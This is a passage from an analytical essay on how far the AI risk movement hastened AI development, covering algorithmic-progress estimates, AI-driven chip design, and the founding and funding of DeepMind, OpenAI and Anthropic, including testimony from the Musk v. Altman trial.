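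Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach puts progress at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly later developers reduce the compute needed to reach a level someone else has already reached. The first model at a new level often uses more compute than necessary, so a follower can use much less without bringing the next level any closer. A figure near threefold is therefore more relevant than sixtyfold to when new capabilities first appear.

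*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small language models trained with and without particular improvements, measuring how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Their savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older type of network, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a far larger gain, 22,000-fold, for the whole period.

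Much of the gap closed with larger models. The older network was an LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. The second-largest gain, 3.7-fold, came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Smaller improvements contributed another 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

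In logarithmic terms, the transformer accounts for 72% of that total. It came from Google, which was scaling up networks for its own products. The better balance between model size and training text accounts for about 16% and came from DeepMind in 2022, but it corrected a rule OpenAI had published in 2020 that recommended too little text for large models. Without the two laboratories, there would have been no mistake to correct. Gundlach and colleagues add that nobody knows how many developers followed OpenAI's rule.

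These shares are rough. The 352-fold figure is extrapolated a very long way, from scaling experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. The experiments also left out improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared better data with better model designs from 2019 to 2025 and found that the data made more difference. But they tested at small scale, so they could easily have missed improvements that help only in large models.

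Google also ranks first by how often developers use its methods. Cottier and colleagues checked the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 for methods introduced by each company. Those models used Google's methods about three times as often as OpenAI's, with Meta and DeepMind further behind. The count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, so it shows how widely a company's work spread but is a poor measure of how much compute that work saved.

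If the best methods save more compute at larger scale, algorithmic progress depends partly on spending. If Google had published the transformer but nobody had trained large models, the transformer would have been much less useful, and researchers might have been slower to notice how good it was. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because budgets were growing. If so, researchers with smaller budgets might have found better ways to train small models, and a world without early spending would have lost less progress than the experiments imply.

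Between late 2022 and early 2025, at least, the leading models improved mainly because they were trained with more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models on a test of knowledge and reasoning and attributed 80% to 90% of the leading models' performance to training compute. They estimated that methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, while the compute used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. The second figure looks too high, because Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, is only about 250 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, the best at the start. But a 250-fold increase is still much larger than 7.5-fold, so the conclusion probably holds.

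When fivefold growth in compute is combined with threefold growth in efficiency on a logarithmic scale, the progress divides roughly into 15% from cheaper chips, 40% from better methods, and 45% from more chips and longer runs. These contributions are harder to separate if the better methods depended on the spending on chips and runs.

### When AI began to shape the chips

Chip development was independent of AI in 2012, but it gradually became less so. Google designed its own AI processor, and Nvidia added 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores to its chips. More recently, Nvidia has made its chips worse at other work to improve them for AI. The speed of its best datacentre GPUs in 64-bit arithmetic peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. In 2025 AMD's best chip was about 63 times faster than Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia has also added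 circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for AI but far too imprecise for most scientific simulations.

The AI boom could therefore have sped up progress in the hardware that made it possible. If ChatGPT set off the boom and OpenAI owed its existence to the movement, the movement would deserve some of the credit for cheaper chips after 2022. But at first the boom increased chip purchases without making chips much cheaper. Epoch AI's figures show quarterly spending on AI chips rising from about $4 billion in early 2023 to $27 billion in mid-2024, while price-performance hardly changed. By the end of 2025 spending had reached $60 billion a quarter.

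Even if AI demand explains the whole rise in the annual growth of computing per dollar, from between 33% and 40% to the recent 49%, the effect is small. Over three years, the faster rate gives 1.2 to 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the older rates would. Training compute, which grows fivefold a year, increases by that much in one to three months. The extra spending matters far more, and Epoch AI reports that investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. Neither the faster rate nor the extra spending could have affected GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on hardware from before the boom.

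## Would DeepMind have existed, and what did it change?

DeepMind was the first frontier lab with a founder from the AI risk movement, and it found its first big investor at one of the movement's conferences. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met in 2009 as researchers at University College London, according to TIME's profile of Legg. They founded the company the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. In August 2010, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's yearly conference, where they got to know Peter Thiel. Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund, invested in DeepMind, followed by Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Google bought the company in January 2014. People from the movement were involved in most of these steps, but some of those people would have been much easier to replace than others.

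### What the founders wanted

Legg's belief that AGI was coming owed little to the movement. He told the podcaster Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed it around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book persuaded him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. That growth would give people a strong incentive to find learning methods that could use both. Legg worked out that during the 2020s it should be possible to train a program on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected big things to happen around then. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his forecast, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

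His worry was closer to the movement's. He took part in LessWrong in its early days, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a prize for his thesis on machine superintelligence. On Halloween 2009 he described a nightmare scenario for the early 2020s to about 50 people in London, which Wood (2009) wrote up in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. He feared that many groups would be building AGI modelled on the brain, and that some would get promising results on ordinary machines and then gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. Nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

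But Legg disagreed with the institute about what to do. In 2009 he argued publicly that betting on a single, provably safe design was almost certain to fail. He wanted the institute to act more like an investor, backing several teams, dropping those that made no progress, and developing ideas about safety in the background until one team came close. DeepMind looks a lot like one of those teams. The institute did influence Legg, but partly by giving him a plan to reject. He had chosen superintelligence as his thesis subject, so he might well have started worrying about it without the institute's help.

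Hassabis needed the movement even less. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he traces his interest in AI to his childhood chess computer and his amazement that someone had programmed a lump of plastic to play so well. He later designed computer games, ran a games company and took a doctorate in neuroscience. All of this would have happened without Yudkowsky's writing. Legg was at University College London to learn what neuroscience could offer a designer of AGI, so the two would probably still have met.

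### Who else would have paid?

They had much more trouble finding money. Hassabis recalls, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, that in 2010 almost nobody was working on AI and everyone thought it was a dead end. Most of the AGI researchers Legg knew kept the term "AGI" out of their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. Ben Goertzel, a former employer of Legg's who had been trying to build AGI for years, was funding some of the work by selling applications. In *The Teenies*, a blog post from around New Year, Legg (2010) told a commenter that he and a few colleagues were looking for funding, and that venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies and expect to sell them at a large profit within several years, didn't seem like the right place to start.

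Few investors in 2010 would have sat through a lecture on building AGI, but Thiel, a venture capitalist, funded the Singularity Summit and shared a stage with Yudkowsky at the 2009 event. According to The New Atlantis, he told the audience that once he found out about the Singularity, a time when machines become smarter than people and transform the world, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

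Hassabis was nervous when his turn to speak came in August 2010. He stalled in his opening sentence before he managed to say "AGI", according to an article carried by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers. Legg spoke about an automatic test for measuring the intelligence of programs. In *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blogger in the audience called it the most interesting talk of the conference. Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel, according to a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm that draws on *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. In the shorter account on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing there. Thiel reportedly supplied about £1.4 million of a first round of £2 million.

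Without the Singularity Institute, there would have been no summit, and Yudkowsky would not have been there to make the introduction. Hassabis might still have reached Thiel or somebody like him. Kurzweil's readers included many rich people in Silicon Valley, and Thiel liked investments that others thought foolish. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, with championing the deal inside the firm when most people saw AI as a dead end. The firm encouraged its partners to make such bets. But a cold approach from two London academics who wanted to build a thinking machine would have been much less likely to succeed than an introduction at a conference on that subject.

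Thiel was hard to replace as a funder for about two years. After that, a team with Hassabis and Legg in it could have found somebody else to pay for its research, though quite possibly by becoming employees of a large company. Legg had forecast in *The Teenies* that more AGI groups would start up "particularly from 2015 onwards", and that they would be increasingly mainstream and well funded, but the change came sooner. A *Book review* on LessWrong, also of Mallaby's biography, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, but it is less strange given that Google and Baidu were bidding against each other for Geoffrey Hinton's company that December, in the auction that DeepMind had also joined.

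The other investors from the movement mattered less. People often name Tallinn beside Thiel as a founding backer, but Tallinn corrected one such statement in a comment under *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. His fund missed the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He was certainly part of the movement by then, since the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2010), named him as a major donor that December. Musk invested even later, and has said he did so more to keep an eye on AI than to make money. Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also bought shares, despite having no obvious interest in AI risk. Since DeepMind could raise money from an investor like that, Tallinn's 1% probably wasn't decisive.

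### The sale to Google

Even in 2014 investors had limited patience. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026), some of DeepMind's backers had gone back on their commitments by that January. Hassabis's plan was to "get a shitload of computers and solve intelligence", which was expensive and gave investors no obvious date for getting their money back. The LessWrong review adds that he disliked spending his time on fundraising and wasn't keen on joining Google either, but gave up a good deal of control so he could get on with the science.

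Reports differ on how much Google paid for DeepMind. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, relayed a figure of $400 million, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported more than $500 million, and 24/7 Wall St. gives $650 million. DeepMind had about 75 employees, according to Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind*, so Google paid between $5 million and $9 million per person. It had paid nearly $15 million per person for Hinton's company a year earlier, so by that measure DeepMind wasn't an extravagant purchase. Payne describes the deal as largely a way to acquire talent and reports that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, led it himself.

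Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind, so Google was replaceable as a buyer. The movement's clearest effect on the deal was the condition that Google set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Efrati called the step unusual, and the founders of an ordinary start-up probably wouldn't have asked for it.

### Atari

DeepMind had one striking result to show its buyers. In December 2013 it published a program that learned to play old Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program used a neural network to estimate the value, Q, of every possible action in a given situation, meaning the total reward it could expect after taking that action. After each action it compared its estimate with a slightly better-informed one:

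target = r + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps later counts for about 37% of a point now. Training then adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the target. Earlier attempts to do this with large networks were often unstable, partly because consecutive moments in a game are so alike. DeepMind's researchers stored past moments and trained on a random selection of them, which helped a lot.

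The first version played seven games and beat an expert human player at three. A version published in *Nature* in 2015 played 49, with the same network design and settings for all of them, and scored at least 75% as well as a professional games tester on 29. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

Most of the ingredients were already public. Q-learning dates from 1989, and an IBM program taught itself backgammon with a neural network in the early 1990s. The University of Alberta had released the software that turned Atari games into a test for AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano published a network in 2013 that learned to drive a simulated racing car from video. Somebody would have combined deep networks with Q-learning soon, probably within a year or two, although a university group might have tested the combination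 on only two games.

### AlphaGo

Go was harder because a typical position offers about 250 legal moves, far too many for a program to check every line of play, and nobody knew how to write down what makes a position good. AlphaGo addressed this with two kinds of network. A policy network, trained first on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players and then by playing against itself, suggested moves worth considering. A value network estimated who would win from a given position. A search procedure used the suggestions to decide which lines to explore and the estimates to judge the resulting positions. Legg said that the network rated the program's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, as unlikely but plausible, and that the search then found it was very good.

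AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 the following March. Many experts had expected a win over a top player to take another decade. But other groups were already working on similar methods. In 2014, researchers in Edinburgh trained convolutional networks to predict expert moves, and a small team at Facebook built Darkforest, which combined such a network with search and played at the level of a strong amateur. Facebook would have needed a far bigger effort to reach Lee's level. It seems reasonable to guess that, without DeepMind, a program would have reached it one to three years later. The range is wide because it depends on whether a company would have paid for a large team to win a board game.

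The match made AI famous for a while, but its effect on Western investment is harder to find. Technology companies were already spending billions of dollars a year on AI deals before it. Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page at Google, announced a move to an "AI first" world some weeks after the match, but Google was already using its own AI chips. Legg made a modest claim for AlphaGo, telling Patel that it "changed some people's minds". He also said that ImageNet, which DeepMind had nothing to do with, was very influential in attracting investment.

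### What Google's money bought

Google's spending on the laboratory is easier to measure. DeepMind's staff cost about $138 million in 2016, or some $345,000 for each of roughly 400 people. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, and the next year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) argues that the sale's great advantage was to give DeepMind a parent with enormous profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic still have to look for money.

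Salaries like these raised researchers' pay everywhere, though the bidding for them had begun before the sale. Legg thinks the more distinctive change was in the size of projects. DeepMind could put bigger teams on more ambitious problems than most university groups could. It also spent a good part of the money on work with little bearing on general AI. Legg mentions fusion reactors, weather forecasting and satellite images of deforestation. He also doesn't regard AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, as a step towards AGI.

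### Did DeepMind take a detour?

DeepMind arguably did little to hasten today's AI, and may even have delayed it, because its leaders backed the wrong approach. In 2009 Legg wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. Other believers in AGI thought much the same. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll of 21 people at an AGI conference that year, who changed their forecasts by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding. (Because of a typing error, some were asked about $1 billion.) Someone who thinks this way hires scientists with ideas about intelligence and looks to the brain for hints.

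According to *What just happened?*, by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, Hassabis and the other senior scientists had strong views about which insights would matter. The few people at the lab who thought seriously about AGI believed that a program would need some kind of body to acquire general intelligence. One team spent years training characters in simulated worlds. For a time it worked on Gaia, a huge virtual world where programs would hunt and eat one another in imitation of evolution, but nothing seems to have come of it. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models and began serious work on large language models only around 2020.

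If those researchers had been at Google Brain or a university instead, some of them would have been working on language, though nobody knows how many. Reinforcement learning was popular in its own right, and OpenAI also spent its early years training programs to play video games. The work proved useful later, too. Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason through problems, and Legg had already said in 2023 that such models would need something like AlphaGo's search to be truly creative. The detour argument is a good reason to doubt that DeepMind brought language models forward by much, but a weaker reason to think that it held them back.

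The opposing argument is that DeepMind made general AI respectable. Legg called DeepMind the first AGI company and pointed out that AGI had been a fringe term not long before. When he tried to hire someone in about 2013 to work on AGI safety, the one person who accepted would do it only part-time, because dropping his other research might have hurt his career.

Yet scientists were slow to change their minds. According to TIME, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought Legg's forecast was crazy until 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. So neither DeepMind's Atari results nor AlphaGo had persuaded two of the people who knew most about deep learning. Even inside DeepMind, the team working directly on AGI around 2018 had to rely mostly on engineers, because too few research scientists wanted to join.

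The case that DeepMind influenced investors and founders is stronger. Google paid a high price for DeepMind, a laboratory with almost no revenue and a plan to build general AI, and anyone raising money for a similar project could now point to that sale. The sale also alarmed Musk, who helped found OpenAI the following year partly in response. DeepMind may well have affected the pace of AI mostly by helping to prompt OpenAI's founding, and only a little through anything it built.

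### With the worry and without it

Legg himself says, "Maybe we've sped things up a bit". He thinks much of the work would have happened before too long anyway, since researchers often find, just as they are about to publish, that someone else has had the same idea. His estimate could be biased in either direction, because as a founder he might like to think that DeepMind mattered, but as someone who worries about AGI he might prefer to think that he didn't bring it closer.

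In the narrow counterfactual, Hassabis and Legg still meet and still want to build AGI, but nobody introduces them to Thiel. There is perhaps a two in three chance that something recognisably like DeepMind appears anyway, either as a start-up that begins smaller and a year or two late, or as a group inside Google or Facebook from about 2013. Otherwise, they stay at universities or join different large companies. Averaged over these possibilities, game-playing programs like AlphaGo arrive one or two years later. Leaving aside whatever OpenAI contributed, language models arrive at about the same time and could even come a little earlier.

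The broad counterfactual changes DeepMind little. Hassabis's ambition had nothing to do with fear, and Legg took his forecast from Kurzweil, who welcomed superhuman machines. Legg might have felt less urgency about starting a company, because he partly wanted one so that people who cared about safety would be working on AGI early. The odds that DeepMind is founded therefore fall somewhat, to about even. Tallinn and Musk would have had less reason to invest, but others could have supplied their share. The delay to game-playing programs grows to perhaps two or three years, and the direct effect on language models remains close to zero. If Google still buys DeepMind, the purchase no longer frightens anyone into founding a rival.

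## Would OpenAI and Anthropic have been founded without worry about AI risk?

Worry about AI probably played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI than in that of DeepMind, and a larger part still in the founding of Anthropic. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted the leading AI developer at the time. For OpenAI's founders that was Google, which already owned DeepMind, and for Anthropic's founders it was OpenAI.

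OpenAI's founders left an unusually full record of their reasons for starting it. In 2024 Musk sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed the organisation's charitable purpose. The case made years of private emails public and went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not rule on the allegations (The Decoder, 2026).

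### The record from 2014 and 2015

Musk had encountered the movement's ideas before OpenAI existed. In 2014 he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and recommended it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 he attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, as did Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, was then working at Google. That month Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research. *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions the gift as a sign that prominent people took the danger seriously.

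Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young start-ups, when he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates the post to February 2015, not long after Bostrom had popularised the idea. In the second part, Altman thanked several people for reading drafts, including Holden Karnofsky, MIRI's head Luke Muehlhauser, and Dario Amodei, a Baidu researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. So Altman was already talking to people at the centre of the movement.

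Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk on 25 May. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, and thought it could hire many of the top 50 or so researchers. Musk answered that this was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman sent a fuller plan to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all".

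These messages are better evidence of the founders' motives than anything they said later, because in 2015 neither man was trying to win a lawsuit. They could still have been flattering each other. Altman knew what worried Musk and would naturally have mentioned it when asking him for money.

### Two stories in court

Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk said the insult came in 2015, after Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia and Musk had complained that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, so the quarrel can't have caused his worry, but it may have made him more willing to fund a rival. He also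 testified that he wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

Musk's account of that period may be self-serving. He said he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether anyone else had claimed the meeting was about AI safety.

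Savitt argued that Musk had wanted to own and run OpenAI, had lost a power struggle and now had "sour grapes". He didn't challenge the idea that AI could be dangerous. Altman testified that Musk at first suggested taking 90% of the shares in a planned for-profit company, then asked for less, but always for a majority. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, when the other founders asked what would happen to that control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Musk's emails support part of this. In September 2017 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly.

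If Musk mainly wanted control, he might have funded a laboratory even if he hadn't feared AI, and the movement would deserve less of the credit or blame for OpenAI. He did start his own for-profit AI company, xAI, in 2023. But the evidence that he wanted control comes from 2017 and later, when OpenAI had begun to produce results and its founders were discussing shares. The emails about danger and Google are from 2015 and 2016, closer to the decision to found OpenAI.

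The two stories can both be true. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified about a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. As Achiam understood it, Musk wanted to build AGI very fast because he was so worried about what someone else would do with it. When Achiam called this unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. Fear apparently made Musk want both speed and control, so worry about AI could end up hastening its development.

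### Which motives needed the movement?

OpenAI's founders wrote to each other much more about who would control AI than about whether AI could be controlled. In February 2016 Musk said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk to explain why he shouldn't have absolute control. They said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his concern that DeepMind's Hassabis might create one.

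The movement helped to alarm OpenAI's founders, but they chose their own response. Their fear of a monopoly differed somewhat from the movement's fear, as some of its members said at once. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Scott Alexander objected that people kept asking who would use superhuman AI, as if someone would certainly be able to control it. He thought that having anybody in control of it, even a villain, would be better than we had any right to expect. OpenAI's plan to share its technology widely made sense as a defence against a monopoly, but could be disastrous if the technology was hard to control. Somebody sent Musk the essay, and Sutskever answered that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI.

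Fear of Google would largely remain in the narrow counterfactual, since Musk had owned shares in DeepMind and knew Page well. It would be much weaker in the broad counterfactual, because someone who sees AI as just another useful technology might dislike Google's lead but would have no reason to fear it. A businessman might still have funded a competitor, though probably one with a product to sell.

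The ambition to build AGI would still have existed in both counterfactuals. Fortune (2025) recounts Altman telling Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort, and that he pursued Sutskever to get him to join. Sutskever had good scientific reasons to be ambitious after AlexNet. But in February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI will kill everyone, had got many people interested in AGI and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot interprets the tweet as Altman retaliating against a critic. The tweet may also be true, in which case some of the ambition came from the AI risk movement.

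Commercial promise does little to explain OpenAI's founding in 2015. Its founders set it up as a non-profit, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that on an early visit he saw interesting work but nothing that fitted Microsoft's commercial interests. By 2017 insiders could see commercial promise. That summer, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his journal that a for-profit company could bring his wealth to $1 billion.

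The mission also helped OpenAI to hire. OpenAI offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year and raised this by $100,000 the day after the launch, when DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers. According to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered one of the researchers about $1.25 million. Altman told Musk that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, and in 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. An ordinary start-up could have offered shares to make up for low pay, but it would have needed investors who believed the shares might be worth something.

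In the narrow counterfactual, a laboratory much like OpenAI has perhaps a slightly better than even chance of opening by about 2017. Altman already had Y Combinator to put it in, since the early plans called it "YC AI", and he had access to rich people. In the broad counterfactual, the chance falls to perhaps one in five. It is more likely there that Sutskever stays at Google, most of the others take the salaries they turned down, and somebody founds a for-profit AGI company two to four years later. The researchers would have kept working on deep learning in all these cases.

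### Who paid for OpenAI?

Musk promised far more than he gave. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others didn't provide. He eventually gave about $38 million in quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI has said that he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). So the non-profit raised about $135 million, much closer to the original $100 million plan than to the $1 billion Musk proposed announcing.

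| Source | Amount | When | Connection to the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About $38 million | 2015–2020 | Alarmed partly by its writings; funded its research |
| Open Philanthropy | $30 million | 2017–2020 | One of its main funders |
| Other donors | Roughly $60 million | From 2015 | Mixed; includes Altman and other investors |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 2019 | None |

Open Philanthropy made its grant more than a year after OpenAI opened, so the grant played no part in the founding. It was about 22% of what OpenAI's non-profit raised, but less than 3% of the total when Microsoft's first $1 billion is included. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021.

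Open Philanthropy's grant came at a useful time. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million in May 2017, according to evidence at the trial, and Open Philanthropy had just promised $10 million a year, half Musk's rate. That July, Sutskever estimated that expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million for the hardware, plus $5 million to $6 million a year to run it. The grant would have covered a good part of that.

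OpenAI had other possible sources of money. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. By March, four or five large companies were interested in a deal that capped their returns at 50 times their investment. Without the grant, OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner. The movement's money may even have delayed that step. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who reported to Musk, wrote that Karnofsky was irked by the plan for a for-profit company and might give a larger sum if OpenAI remained a non-profit. Altman suggested $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't made a firm commitment.

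Microsoft had commercial reasons to back OpenAI. In 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of cloud computing for $10 million, and wanted OpenAI to promote its cloud service in return. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the demand for promotion. Scott testified that Microsoft later wanted an insight into AI because it was falling behind Google. That motive didn't depend on fear of AI, but Microsoft still needed a laboratory worth investing in. OpenAI created a capped-profit company in March 2019, explaining that it had been unable to raise enough money as a non-profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

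### What a board seat was worth

Open Philanthropy explained in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for its grant depended on the partnership that came with it, and that the grant wasn't mainly meant to give OpenAI more money. Karnofsky joined the board and planned to visit roughly once a week to encourage safety research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

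*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), a blog post written soon afterwards, offered a less flattering explanation. If the money wasn't very important to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously approval. The grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so to anyone in the movement deciding where to work, it looked like a strong endorsement of a laboratory that worked mostly on making AI more capable.

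Open Philanthropy's endorsement could well have mattered more than its money. The $30 million was small beside Microsoft's investments, but an endorsement can help attract researchers, and a few exceptional ones can change what a laboratory works on. Two of the most important recruits with ties to the movement were Dario Amodei, who later oversaw much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Paul Christiano, who led early work on the training method later used for ChatGPT. Both were already at OpenAI before the grant, and the grant announcement disclosed that they were also advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The grant can't have recruited them, although it may have attracted others and made it easier for them all to stay.

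OpenAI's stated concern for safety first drew such people to the company, and Musk and Altman had announced that concern without Open Philanthropy's help. An AGI company that dismissed the danger would have had to hire other people. It could have found able engineers, but it is harder to say whether they would have made the same bet on language models.

### Anthropic

After Musk called Achiam a jackass in 2018, Dario Amodei gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy inscribed with a message telling him never to stop being a jackass for safety. Amodei left OpenAI less than three years later. He and his sister founded Anthropic in 2021 with five former colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-3. They had fallen out with Altman over safety, the Microsoft deal, how OpenAI released GPT-3, and whether they could trust him. They also wanted to run their own company, and to start it soon because the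 cost of training a leading model kept rising.

The movement funded a much larger share of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Tallinn led the first investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had no particular connection to the movement. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist who was later convicted of fraud, led the second round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. His companies supplied about $500 million of that, roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then.

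Anthropic's early funding would therefore have been hard to replace on the same terms. Its early investors cared about what the company said about catastrophe, and at least some would have refused to fund an otherwise identical company that ignored the subject. Later money came from ordinary commercial sources. Google invested about $300 million around the end of 2022, and Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024.

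Anthropic's main reason for building leading models is that safety researchers need them. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, and safety methods that work on small models may fail on large ones. The company also argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful developers at the frontier, where they can influence laws and set standards that competitors feel obliged to match. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

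Some people in the movement think these are excuses. They point out that Anthropic's founders had already helped scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had published findings that competitors could use to do the same. After warning about a race, the founders joined it by starting another company. In the critics' view, Anthropic is less reckless than OpenAI but still reckless, and its safety research doesn't make up for the time lost. They add that the company's friends in the movement kept sending it money and engineers long after it began competing for customers.

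The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether OpenAI and Google would have moved just as fast without Anthropic. Critics have the stronger case on one point, because every competitor in a race can claim that "it would have happened anyway." But to settle the question, critics need to show that the work Anthropic's founders did on capable models would otherwise have come much later, not just that the founders worked hard on it.

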